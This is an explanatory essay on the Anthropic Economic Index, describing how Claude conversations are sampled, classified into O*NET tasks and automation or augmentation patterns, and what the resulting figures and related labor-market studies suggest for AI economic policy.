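# The Anthropic Economic Index: company usage data as evidence for AI economic policy

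## What is the Economic Index, and how does it turn conversations into economic data?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people use Claude, the family of AI models developed and sold by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic published the first report in February 2025. For each report, the company takes a large sample of conversations, has Claude label them, and releases totals, such as the share of the sample that concerns debugging software or planning lessons, and how far people hand the work over to the model. Because the labels come from a US government catalog of occupations, economists can compare the totals with official figures on jobs and pay. In June 2025, the company added the Economic Futures Program, which funds outside research and policy proposals on AI and the economy.

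The Anthropic Economic Index is one of the few sources that show which tasks people bring to an AI model. Anthropic sells the model being studied, Claude, and also uses Claude to do the measuring. How far policymakers can rely on the figures depends first on how Anthropic turns conversations into data.

### The evidence before 2025

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, an approach David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued for in 2003. Either a worker or a machine can perform each task, such as debugging code or cutting hair. Autor later showed that machines that take over some tasks often make workers more valuable in others, so demand for labor can rise. In 2018, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added a model in which automation also creates new tasks. In the model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, for example, AI leaves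 some of a nurse's tasks unchanged, helps with others, takes over a few and adds new ones. On this view, answering whether AI will replace nurses requires evidence about each of their tasks.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Index paper, reviewed the existing evidence, much of which consisted of forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labeled 70 occupations and trained a statistical model on them to predict which other occupations computers could take over. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had language models rate individual tasks, and predicted that 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Ratings like these measure theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do. An occupation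 can have a high exposure score even if nobody has used a model for any of those tasks.

Controlled experiments had meanwhile measured how much AI tools help with writing, customer service, programming and several other kinds of work, one domain at a time. One broader survey found that half of the workers in Danish occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT by late 2023, and another found that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. But surveys depend on what people remember and report, are run only at intervals, and cannot cover thousands of separate tasks.

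The AI companies already had a record of those tasks in their users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains why so little of it had reached the public. People tell these systems private and commercial secrets, and human reviewers would have to read repetitive and sometimes distressing material. Competitors can learn from usage figures who a company's customers are. There are also millions of messages a day, too many for any staff to read.

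### The launch and Jack Clark's case for publishing

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former Bloomberg reporter, co-wrote both papers and has made the public case for the Index since its launch. He seems to have acted as a sponsor of the research. The first Index paper credits him and two other co-founders with guidance, support and discussion. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design, and Kunal Handa led the experiments.

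Clark, then Anthropic's head of policy, argued in Axios' launch story, *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, that a society going through an AI revolution needs information about how the technology is affecting it, and that Anthropic could contribute data. Clark said that a carmaker knows how fast its new car will go, whereas AI developers release systems without knowing everything they can do. Clark also wanted the industry to make itself "legible to the rest of the world" through both companies' statements and data.

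By June 2026 the argument had become more urgent. On Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in the episode *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), Clark said that knowledge of the technology stays inside the companies by default, and that any data they share regularly, including the Index, gives everyone else a better chance to prepare. He expects AI use to jump suddenly and regards the Index as practice for that moment. Within a year or two, he expects to be showing a policymaker where a graph has turned steep and hoping for action. One of the hosts then asked whether the public should be comfortable with a small and unrepresentative group of AI researchers deciding what it gets to know. Clark answered that the law should eventually require the companies to release such information. That is a fair answer, but with it Clark concedes the host's point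 for now, because Anthropic chooses what to measure and release until such a law exists.

Sarah Heck, then Anthropic's head of policy programs and partnerships, was the public voice of the Economic Futures Program, rather than Clark. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*, quoted Heck on wanting more people to study AI's economic impact. Clark's link to the program dates from March 2026, when Clark became Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and leader of the new Anthropic Institute, which took in the company's Economic Research and Societal Impacts teams. The economists do their own research and fund outside research, according to their team page, Anthropic's *Economics*. In the Institute's May research agenda, Anthropic (2026) promised to release more detailed Index data more often, as an "early warning signal" of disruption.

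### How Clio works

The Index relies on Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), a system in which Claude reads conversations and people at Anthropic see only aggregates. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio for general research and for catching misuse, before anyone applied it to economics. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in 2026.

A run begins with a sample of conversations. For its main analysis, the first Index paper used one million from the week of December 16 to 23, 2024, all from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the company's chat website. It left out business customers, both those on team plans and those whose software calls Claude through the company's programming interface. This exclusion is in tension with the claim by Handa and colleagues that their method captures AI use as it naturally occurs in the workplace, although people surely do a good deal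 of office work through personal accounts.

Clio then extracts a set of attributes, called facets, from every conversation. Ordinary software can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. Claude extracts the rest, such as the task the user wanted done, under instructions to leave out private details. Later steps use a short summary in place of the conversation.

Clio then groups the summaries by meaning. A small language model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts these points into a chosen number of groups. It places that many centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Claude reads a sample from each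 group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Finally, Claude helps arrange the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen topics and work down to thousands. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's shorter account for the public, credits Claude with all of these steps, but conventional software does the embedding and k-means. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run over 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

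Each step loses information. A summary can miss sarcasm or slang. A conversation that moved from tax to poetry goes into only one cluster, and a description that fits most of a cluster may fit some of its conversations badly. The minimum sizes are meant to hide anything that only a few people do, so rare uses disappear however important they are.

To test the whole chain, Tamkin and colleagues needed conversations whose subjects they already knew. They generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages, starting from broad categories, dividing those into narrower ones and producing transcripts for each. Clio then built its own clusters from the transcripts alone and assigned them to the broad categories. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is a strong result, but the test was fairly easy. Each artificial chat grew out of a single topic,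 which real chats often don't, and the score covers only broad categories, while the Index requires much finer classification.

### From conversation to task, occupation and wage

By default, Clio describes clusters in words Claude chooses, such as "web and mobile application development". No statistical office counts jobs under that heading, so the Index replaces clusters that emerge from the data with a fixed list of task statements from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET describes each occupation by the tasks its members perform, and the version Handa and colleagues used has 19,530 task statements.

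The list was too long for Claude to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged it as a tree. They embedded the task statements and used k-means to sort them into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude then proposed a broader task for each neighborhood, merged duplicates, assigned every statement to its best parent and renamed the parents to match their contents. Each level was meant to have the same fraction of the entries in the level below it, which for a tree of L levels is (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)). With three levels, 12 entries at the top and 19,530 at the bottom, that fraction is about 1/40, which gives about 484 entries in the middle level. The finished tree has 474 there.

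Before a conversation enters the tree, a smaller Claude model screens it by answering yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" This is a low bar. Deep Ganguli, who led the research team, told Axios that the filter kept only conversations that were actually about work, but when Handa and colleagues checked, 23% of the conversations that passed were not about work. They defend keeping these conversations because planning your own diet resembles a dietitian's task and planning a holiday resembles a travel agent's. That defense is reasonable if the goal is to map what Claude can help with, but the 23% matters to anyone using the data to study what is happening in workplaces.

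Claude then works down the tree, picking the best of the 12 top entries, then the best of the entries below that one, then a single O\*NET task. On an average path, it compares roughly 90 options instead of 19,530. Each conversation counts once, under one task, regardless of its length. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and report similar results.

Anthropic publishes a task only if at least 15 conversations from at least 5 different accounts fall under it. The rule protects users and removes statistical noise, but it also means researchers cannot tell whether a missing task has no users, a few users, or one very heavy user. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted just over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, less than a fifth of the list, so most tasks are missing.

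The step from tasks to occupations is arithmetic. Some tasks belong to several occupations, and the Index splits their conversations evenly. If n(t) is the number of conversations under task t, and k(t) the number of occupations that share the task, then

usage of an occupation = the sum of n(t) / k(t) over all its tasks.

A task with 900 conversations and three occupations thus adds 300 to each. The even split is a convention. The data do not show whether the three occupations use Claude equally for that task, and one may employ fifty times as many people as another. Handa and colleagues then assigned each occupation its median US wage from O\*NET. A claim that Claude use peaks among well-paid occupations is therefore about typical American pay for that kind of work. It does not show what the users earn, and many of them live in other countries.

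### Automation and augmentation

A separate facet records how the person and Claude worked together. Claude chooses among five patterns, and the Index sorts these into two groups.

| Pattern | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the whole task with little further interaction | Asks for a report in a different file format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Returns with results from outside the chat until the task is done | Pastes in one error message after another |
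| Task iteration | Augmentation | Judges Claude's drafts and asks for changes | Wants firmer figures in a marketing plan |
| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation | Asks how a neural network works |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check the person's own work | Submits a finished formula for review |

When a conversation mixes patterns, Claude is instructed to name the most frequent one, and to answer "None" freely when the pattern is unclear.

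Economists use "automation" to mean replacing human labor and "augmentation" to mean making it more productive. The Index uses these words to describe how people interact with Claude in a chat, so its labels can differ from the economic effect. Having Claude reformat a document counts as automation, though the person may use the hour saved to do better work. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may be doing so instead of hiring a lawyer, but the Index counts that conversation as augmentation. Handa and colleagues point out that people may also rework an answer after copying it elsewhere, so true augmentation could be higher than their figures.

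The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration is small, but it matters because the first counts as automation and the second as augmentation. Clark told Axios at the launch that the distinctions between handing over a task and working on it back and forth were "subtle and emerging". Under the 2025 definitions, a conversation is a feedback loop if the person brings back a result from the outside world, such as an error message, and task iteration if they bring back their own judgment. Anthropic's June report (2026) still counts directive and feedback-loop conversations as automation, but its example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which looks like task iteration under the earlier wording. The example may just be careless, but a reader comparing automation shares across reports would want to know whether the classifier's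 instructions changed too.

### One conversation, followed through

Suppose that in December 2024 a user with a free account pastes a broken database query into Claude, along with the error it produced. Claude rewrites the query. The user runs it, gets a different error and pastes that in too. Claude corrects the query again, and the user leaves.

The conversation happens to be sampled. It passes the screen because fixing a query is clearly something people do for work. Claude then works down the tree, choosing the branch for information technology at the top, a heading about programming and debugging computer systems below it, and the O\*NET task of performing initial debugging by reviewing logs or pieces of code at the bottom. The resulting record doesn't include the database or anything else the user asked for, such as help with an apology to a customer who was waiting for the data. The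 choice of task was also close to arbitrary, because O\*NET has a separate and very similar task about diagnosing and resolving system problems.

Thousands of other people debug code with Claude in the same week, so the task easily clears the threshold. Suppose O\*NET lists the task under only one occupation, software testers. That occupation gains one conversation, which enters the wage analysis at a software tester's median pay. The Index classifies the conversation as a feedback loop, a form of automation, because the user came back with error messages. If the user had instead asked why the query failed and how to avoid the mistake, Claude might have given the same corrected query, but the conversation would have counted as learning, a form of augmentation.

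Each conversation is recorded as one count under a task, an occupation and a pattern. The count is the same whether the user is a software tester, a biology student or the owner of a small shop. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying Claude users and linking their responses to their usage. Anthropic reports that managers made up 23% of respondents in the linked sample, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for things other than managing. The Index's occupation totals therefore describe kinds of work and are a poor guide to how many members of a profession use Claude.

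Later reports have recovered some of the other lost detail. Since September 2025 the Index has covered API traffic, in which other software calls Claude, mostly for businesses. The January 2026 report added labels for whether a conversation was for work, study or private life, and for whether Claude appeared to succeed. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling and began classifying each conversation's main output into more than 30 types, such as documents, explanations and scripts. Our user's corrected query would now get one of these labels. Anthropic cannot observe whether the query ran the third time or whether anybody used the data it fetched, because that happened after the user closed the chat.

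## What do the figures show about work, and what can policy take from them?

The first Index figures, from December 2024 and January 2025, showed heavy use in a few kinds of work and light use across many others. Handa and colleagues found that 37.2% of conversations concerned computer and mathematical tasks, a field that employs about 4% of US workers. Arts, design and media came next with 10.3%. Use was highest in well-paid occupations such as programming and low at both ends of the pay scale. Waiters and anesthesiologists both had low use, probably because their jobs involve physical work.

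About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half, and 4% in at least three quarters. These percentages are easy to read too much into, because a task counted once it reached the 15-conversation threshold. Physical therapists reached the 25% mark through conversations about research and patient education, and some of the people asking were presumably patients. By January 2026 the share of occupations at the quarter mark had grown to 49%, but Anthropic combined all its reports so far to get that figure, so it could not have fallen.

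### Delegation, and a trend that reversed

Handa and colleagues classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. In its September report, Anthropic (2025) found automation in 77% of API traffic, compared with about half of Claude.ai conversations. The 77% is a share of requests, so one firm that sends a million requests counts for more than a thousand firms that send a hundred each. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) instead reported the figure as three-quarters of companies using Claude for "full task delegation". Anthropic also analyzes each API request without linking it to earlier ones, which probably makes some back-and-forth work look like simple delegation.

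Anthropic concluded that automation on Claude.ai was rising, but more slowly than its August 2025 figure had suggested. Directive conversations, in which people hand over the whole task, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, when automation overtook augmentation by 49% to 47%. Three months later, augmentation led again by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged people to collaborate more. It had also switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations, but expected this to have only a modest effect. A policy based on the August figure would have needed revision within months.

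The September report also introduced a geographic measure, which divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, so its share of use was about twice its share of that population. Richer countries generally scored higher. Within the United States, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences between states. States with low use were catching up, and in January Anthropic estimated that use per person could be equal across the country in two to five years. With three more months of data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years.

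### Time saved, failures and the productivity estimate

For the January 2026 report, Anthropic sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 13 to 20, 2025. Claude estimated that the tasks on Claude.ai would take a person an average of 3.1 hours alone and took 15 minutes with Claude's help. For API traffic, the estimates were 1.7 hours alone and 5 minutes with Claude. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. In API traffic, the success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. Users choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid tasks they expect to fail, so these rates could overstate how well Claude would do on all the tasks in a job.

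Anthropic then worked out what such savings would mean for the US economy if use became widespread. The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics under which a gain in one activity raises total productivity roughly in proportion to that activity's share of the economy:

gain from a task = ln(time without AI / time with AI)

total gain = the sum over all tasks of (the task's share of wages × its gain).

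If AI cuts a task from an hour to ten minutes, the gain is ln(6), or about 1.79. If that task accounts for 0.1% of all wages, the speedup adds about 0.18% to productivity. Anthropic summed these gains, allowed for the extra investment that higher productivity would attract, and spread the result over ten years. It estimated 1.8 percentage points of additional labor productivity growth a year from both the Claude.ai and the API data.

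That figure assumes Claude always succeeds. To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, so a task that succeeds two times in three would add 0.12% in the example above. The estimate fell to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for API traffic. Multiplying 1.8 by the average success rates gives almost the same results, 1.2 for Claude.ai (1.8 × 0.67) and 0.9 for the API (1.8 × 0.49). Even one extra point a year would return US productivity growth to its pace of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

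Assumptions about how the tasks in a job fit together matter as much. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom, and if tasks in most jobs depend on each other in this way, the slow ones hold back the whole job. Under a fairly strong version of that assumption, and accounting for failures, the estimate drops to 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for API traffic. If workers can instead shift their time toward the tasks AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, without accounting for failures.

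Anthropic discloses the choice that affects the estimate most in a footnote. The calculation includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of a million, a cutoff Anthropic picked because it reproduced an earlier study's estimate of 1.8 points a year. The match is therefore not independent confirmation. A cutoff of 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. The success rates are also out of date, because Anthropic has released much stronger models since November 2025. For policymakers, the useful result is that allowing for failures removed between a third and nearly half of the projected gain.

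### More kinds of use, and more experienced users

The March 2026 report covers February 5 to 12. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24% in November. Some coding had moved to API traffic, and new users were asking about sports results and home repairs. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on vacation. The average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

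The top ten tasks' share of conversations could have fallen from 24% to 19% even if people did more of those tasks. If total use had tripled from 100 million conversations to 300 million, for example, the top ten would have grown from 24 million conversations to 57 million. Both samples contained a million conversations regardless of total use, so the shares alone cannot show whether any kind of use grew or shrank. An official who took a falling share of coding to mean that AI was putting less pressure on programmers could be badly wrong.

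Anthropic also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group used Claude more for work and was about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap narrowed to 3 points when comparing the same kind of task, and was 4 points after further adjustments for factors such as country and choice of model. People may get better at using Claude with practice, in which case early adopters would pull ahead and training would be worth paying for. But people who got poor results are more likely to have quit, and they are missing from the experienced group. Following the same people over time would help separate the two explanations.

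### Long tasks and a survey

By June 2026 much of the work had moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cowork, a similar tool for office tasks. Both can work for long stretches without a person. With continuous sampling, Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% on weekends, and that tax questions reached eight times their usual May level just before the US filing deadline. The main output was an explanation in 17% of chat and Cowork conversations, a document or report in 15%, and guidance in 11%.

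People delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Part of the difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model. Automation can therefore rise because customers switch products, even if the work they need done stays the same.

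For the linked survey, Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from each of about 9,700 respondents between mid-May and early June. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time, but over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. These self-reports are weak evidence against the fear that delegation erodes skills, since people can lose a skill without noticing. The sample also leaves out infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women.

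Anthropic last updated the Index's data page on June 26, 2026. The newer work on the company's economics team page consists of studies separate from the Index, including one that covers 207,000 research sessions by scientists.

### From use to jobs

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two Anthropic economists, built a measure called observed exposure in March 2026 to connect the use of Claude with employment. It starts with the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and keeps those with enough work-related use of Claude. Automated use counts in full and augmentation counts half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If a clerk spends half the day on a task that Claude automates, 30% on one where Claude assists, and the rest on tasks where nobody uses Claude, the job scores 50% + 15% = 65%.

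Computer programmers had an observed exposure of 75% and data entry workers 67%, while 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Across computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure was 33%, against a theoretical 94%. Anthropic then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those at zero. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have shown a white-collar recession but could have missed a smaller effect.

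The one worrying sign was that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school, so the drop need not show up as unemployment.

Payroll records show a similar pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision, with data through June, put the gap at 19%. It found no such gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people.

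The 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper used the Index to separate automation from augmentation, which theoretical scores could not do. It found that the declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks. In the revision, employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. This pattern would be expected if AI were the cause, but the evidence does not show that it is. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their payroll sample. They call their findings descriptive.

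Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, tracked the mix of occupations across the whole workforce, arguing that any important restructuring would show up there. According to Anthropic's summary, they found nothing remarkable in October 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for early harm among young workers in certain jobs, a group small enough that a measure of the whole workforce can easily hide such harm. The two teams agree that there has been no general upheaval, and disagree mainly about whether trouble in this group is an early warning of one.

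The studies conflict more sharply over wages. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, joined Index data to pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted and base pay did not. Totals for an occupation could hide a fall in employment among its youngest workers, which might explain part of the disagreement about jobs, but not the one about pay. Edlich and Slok present their result as causal, but two or three years of data are weak support for that claim, especially as the effect is largest among low-paid workers and absent among top earners.

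Data on unemployment among new graduates have not settled the question either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. But a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead counts as employed, so this finding is compatible with the payroll gap.

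Employers' own accounts fit the hiring explanation. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because a position was eliminated (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Contractors, especially those abroad, were affected early (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). Anthropic's researchers chose the companies for variety, and all were customers, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to American business in general, but the interviews are better evidence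 of how the change happens. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic itself, where junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring.

So far, none of this matches the most alarming forecasts. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described the contrast as a sharp tension. Both could still be right, since most of Amodei's five years remain.

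Anthropic published a model by Korinek and colleagues (2026) with its *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. The model projects the US economy in 2030 from assumptions, and readers enter the most important ones: how capable AI will be and how widely businesses will use it. In scenarios with up to about twice the normal growth rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. In scenarios with faster growth than any in economic history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects.

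### What policymakers can use

The Index can help a state labor agency decide where to look when it has money for a training program. It shows which tasks are moving from chat to the more automated API traffic, a shift Anthropic expects to come before larger changes in the jobs involved. Customer service was already prominent in API traffic, and the share of automated sales outreach at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. The agency can also compare its state's use with that of neighboring states. Observed exposure and the payroll evidence together suggest that it should keep a closer watch on people in their early twenties trying to enter exposed occupations than on those already in them.

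The agency cannot learn from the Index whether those people have lost out. A company's decision not to advertise a job does not appear in its conversations with Claude, so the agency would need payroll records, job postings and surveys. The Index also cannot show changes in pay, because it takes each occupation's wage from official statistics. The choice of policy also depends on whether companies are laying people off or hiring less, because unemployment insurance generally goes to people who have lost a job and does little for those who have never had one.

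Usage data help least in choosing a remedy. Retraining, hiring subsidies and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, could all look sensible for an occupation with high observed exposure. To find out whether retraining helps young people who would once have gone into customer service, an agency would have to offer it to some of them and compare their jobs and pay a year or two later with those of similar people who didn't get it.

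## Do the figures hold for AI use in general?

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first Index paper, uses only conversations with Claude. Handa and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that data from other companies would differ in important ways, because their models, products and users differ. Studies by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google now give some idea of how large those differences are.

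### One company's users

Most Americans who use a chatbot use ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 44% used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, according to the newsletter *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent*. The technology news site The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users worldwide by the end of July 2025, about a tenth of all adults. A habit specific to Claude's customers could therefore be prominent in the Index but rare in AI use as a whole.

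Claude's users differ from the working population. In the survey that Anthropic linked to usage data in 2026, about 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey does not represent the public. It may not represent Claude users well either, because people chose whether to answer. That self-selection is less likely to explain the figure for computing jobs, which roughly matches computing's share of Claude use.

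ChatGPT once had a similar gender imbalance. About 80% of its early users had typically masculine names, but that gap has since closed, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a large study of ChatGPT.

The gender imbalance affects the Index's results. Among Anthropic's respondents, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's in similar occupations. If half of the respondents had been women, and the extra women had behaved like those in the survey, the average automation share would have been about 2.8 points lower (0.38 × 7.3). That change is small, but it is larger than automation's 2-point lead over augmentation in August 2025.

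OpenAI and Microsoft have run similar studies on their own chatbots, and *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the three methods.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Claude | Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Conversations | About 1 million | About 200,000 | About 1 million |
| Labeling model | Claude | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
| Labels | O\*NET tasks | O\*NET intermediate work activities | O\*NET intermediate work activities |
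| Results reported for | Tasks, occupations and skills | Intermediate activities, then possible effects on occupations | Broader "generalized" activities, and 24 categories of OpenAI's own |

An intermediate work activity is broader than a task, and many occupations can share it. Two debugging tasks that O\*NET lists separately would probably fall under the same activity, so nobody can compare Claude and ChatGPT task by task from the published results. Comparing them by occupation requires assuming which occupation each activity belongs to.

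The companies' broad findings are still similar. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reviews their studies and concludes that people treat chatbots as general-purpose assistants, and that Claude is used more for coding. It also reports Microsoft's finding that AI is most applicable to jobs built around communication, mathematics and office work. AI use in general therefore seems to be concentrated in desk work, while the very high share of coding in Anthropic's data is at least partly due to Claude's particular customers.

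The companies' figures on delegation are much harder to reconcile. Anthropic counts about half of Claude.ai conversations as automation. On ChatGPT, 56% of work messages ask the model to perform a task ("doing"), according to UNU. Google found that attempts to automate a task from end to end made up less than 10% of conversations with its own AI products about non-routine cognitive work. If someone asks for a first draft of a letter and then rewrites it in a word processor, Anthropic would probably count the conversation as automation and OpenAI would count the message as "doing", but Google has a separate category for partial drafting.

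The studies also count different units, so a debugging session with twenty requests counts once in the Index and twenty times in a study of messages. On the blog forklightning, one of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study called classifying messages "an art rather than a science" and noted that many people keep everything in one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics. Some of the gap between 10% and 56% may reflect real differences between users, but one company would have to apply another's definitions to its own data to find out how much.

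Google also found workers in many manual and technical trades using AI on the job, although nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no use. Some of the 30% of US workers with zero observed exposure may therefore be using a chatbot other than Claude.

### Conversations that drop out

For the first paper, Anthropic discarded conversations that did not seem to involve an occupational task. The AI Observatory, a research project made public in August 2026, can help show what such a filter removes. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, led the work. According to Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review), they and their colleagues combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. The collection has 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including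 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' own reports.

According to second-hand accounts of the project, Anthropic's method would drop about 48% of the Observatory's conversations as non-work. If so, the filter makes a large difference to estimates of how people use AI in general. Computing made up 37.2% of the conversations in the first paper. If the filter had also removed 48% of Claude conversations, and none of those had been about computing, computing's share of all Claude conversations would have been about 19%.

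Dropping these conversations is reasonable for a study of work, though, and the filter was if anything too loose, since 23% of the conversations it kept were not about work. Anthropic has also counted personal use and coursework since January 2026, and its March figures show that at most 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work. It is a mistake, however, to quote the early percentages as shares of all AI use.

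The 48% also depends on who volunteered, because datasets of shared conversations can contain very little work. Two Washington Post journalists sorted 458 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT-style chats, and classed 21% as creative writing and roleplay, 18% as homework help, 15% as work and 7% as coding, according to Willison (2024). WildChat's users let researchers publish their conversations in exchange for access to a chatbot, and few people would share a client's contract on those terms. A filter that keeps only work conversations will remove a great deal from such a dataset, and probably less from the conversations of people who pay to use Claude for their jobs.

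In a check designed for another purpose, Handa and colleagues had Clio group 2.8 million conversations without filtering out non-work, then matched each group to an O\*NET task. The broad occupational categories ranked in almost the same order as in the main analysis, so leaving out non-work seems to have had little effect on which fields ranked highest. The check can't show how much use is personal, because it assigned every group to an occupational task.

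Companies also exclude other data. The Decoder reported that OpenAI left out logged-out users, people under 18, deleted or banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic collaboration covering 249,834 Claude conversations, Anthropic first removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up fewer than 5%. These exclusions probably matter little for labor economics, but they matter far more to researchers studying companionship, sexual content or misuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes the companies for leaving details of this kind of user behavior out of what they publish.

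### Claude as the judge

Claude assigns nearly all the labels in the Index, so its mistakes become errors in the data. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged Claude's choice acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top of the task hierarchy, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual O\*NET tasks. With only 150 conversations, the true rate for individual tasks could easily be anywhere from 80% to 92%. The conversations also came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, because its privacy rules allow staff to read those. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary ones.

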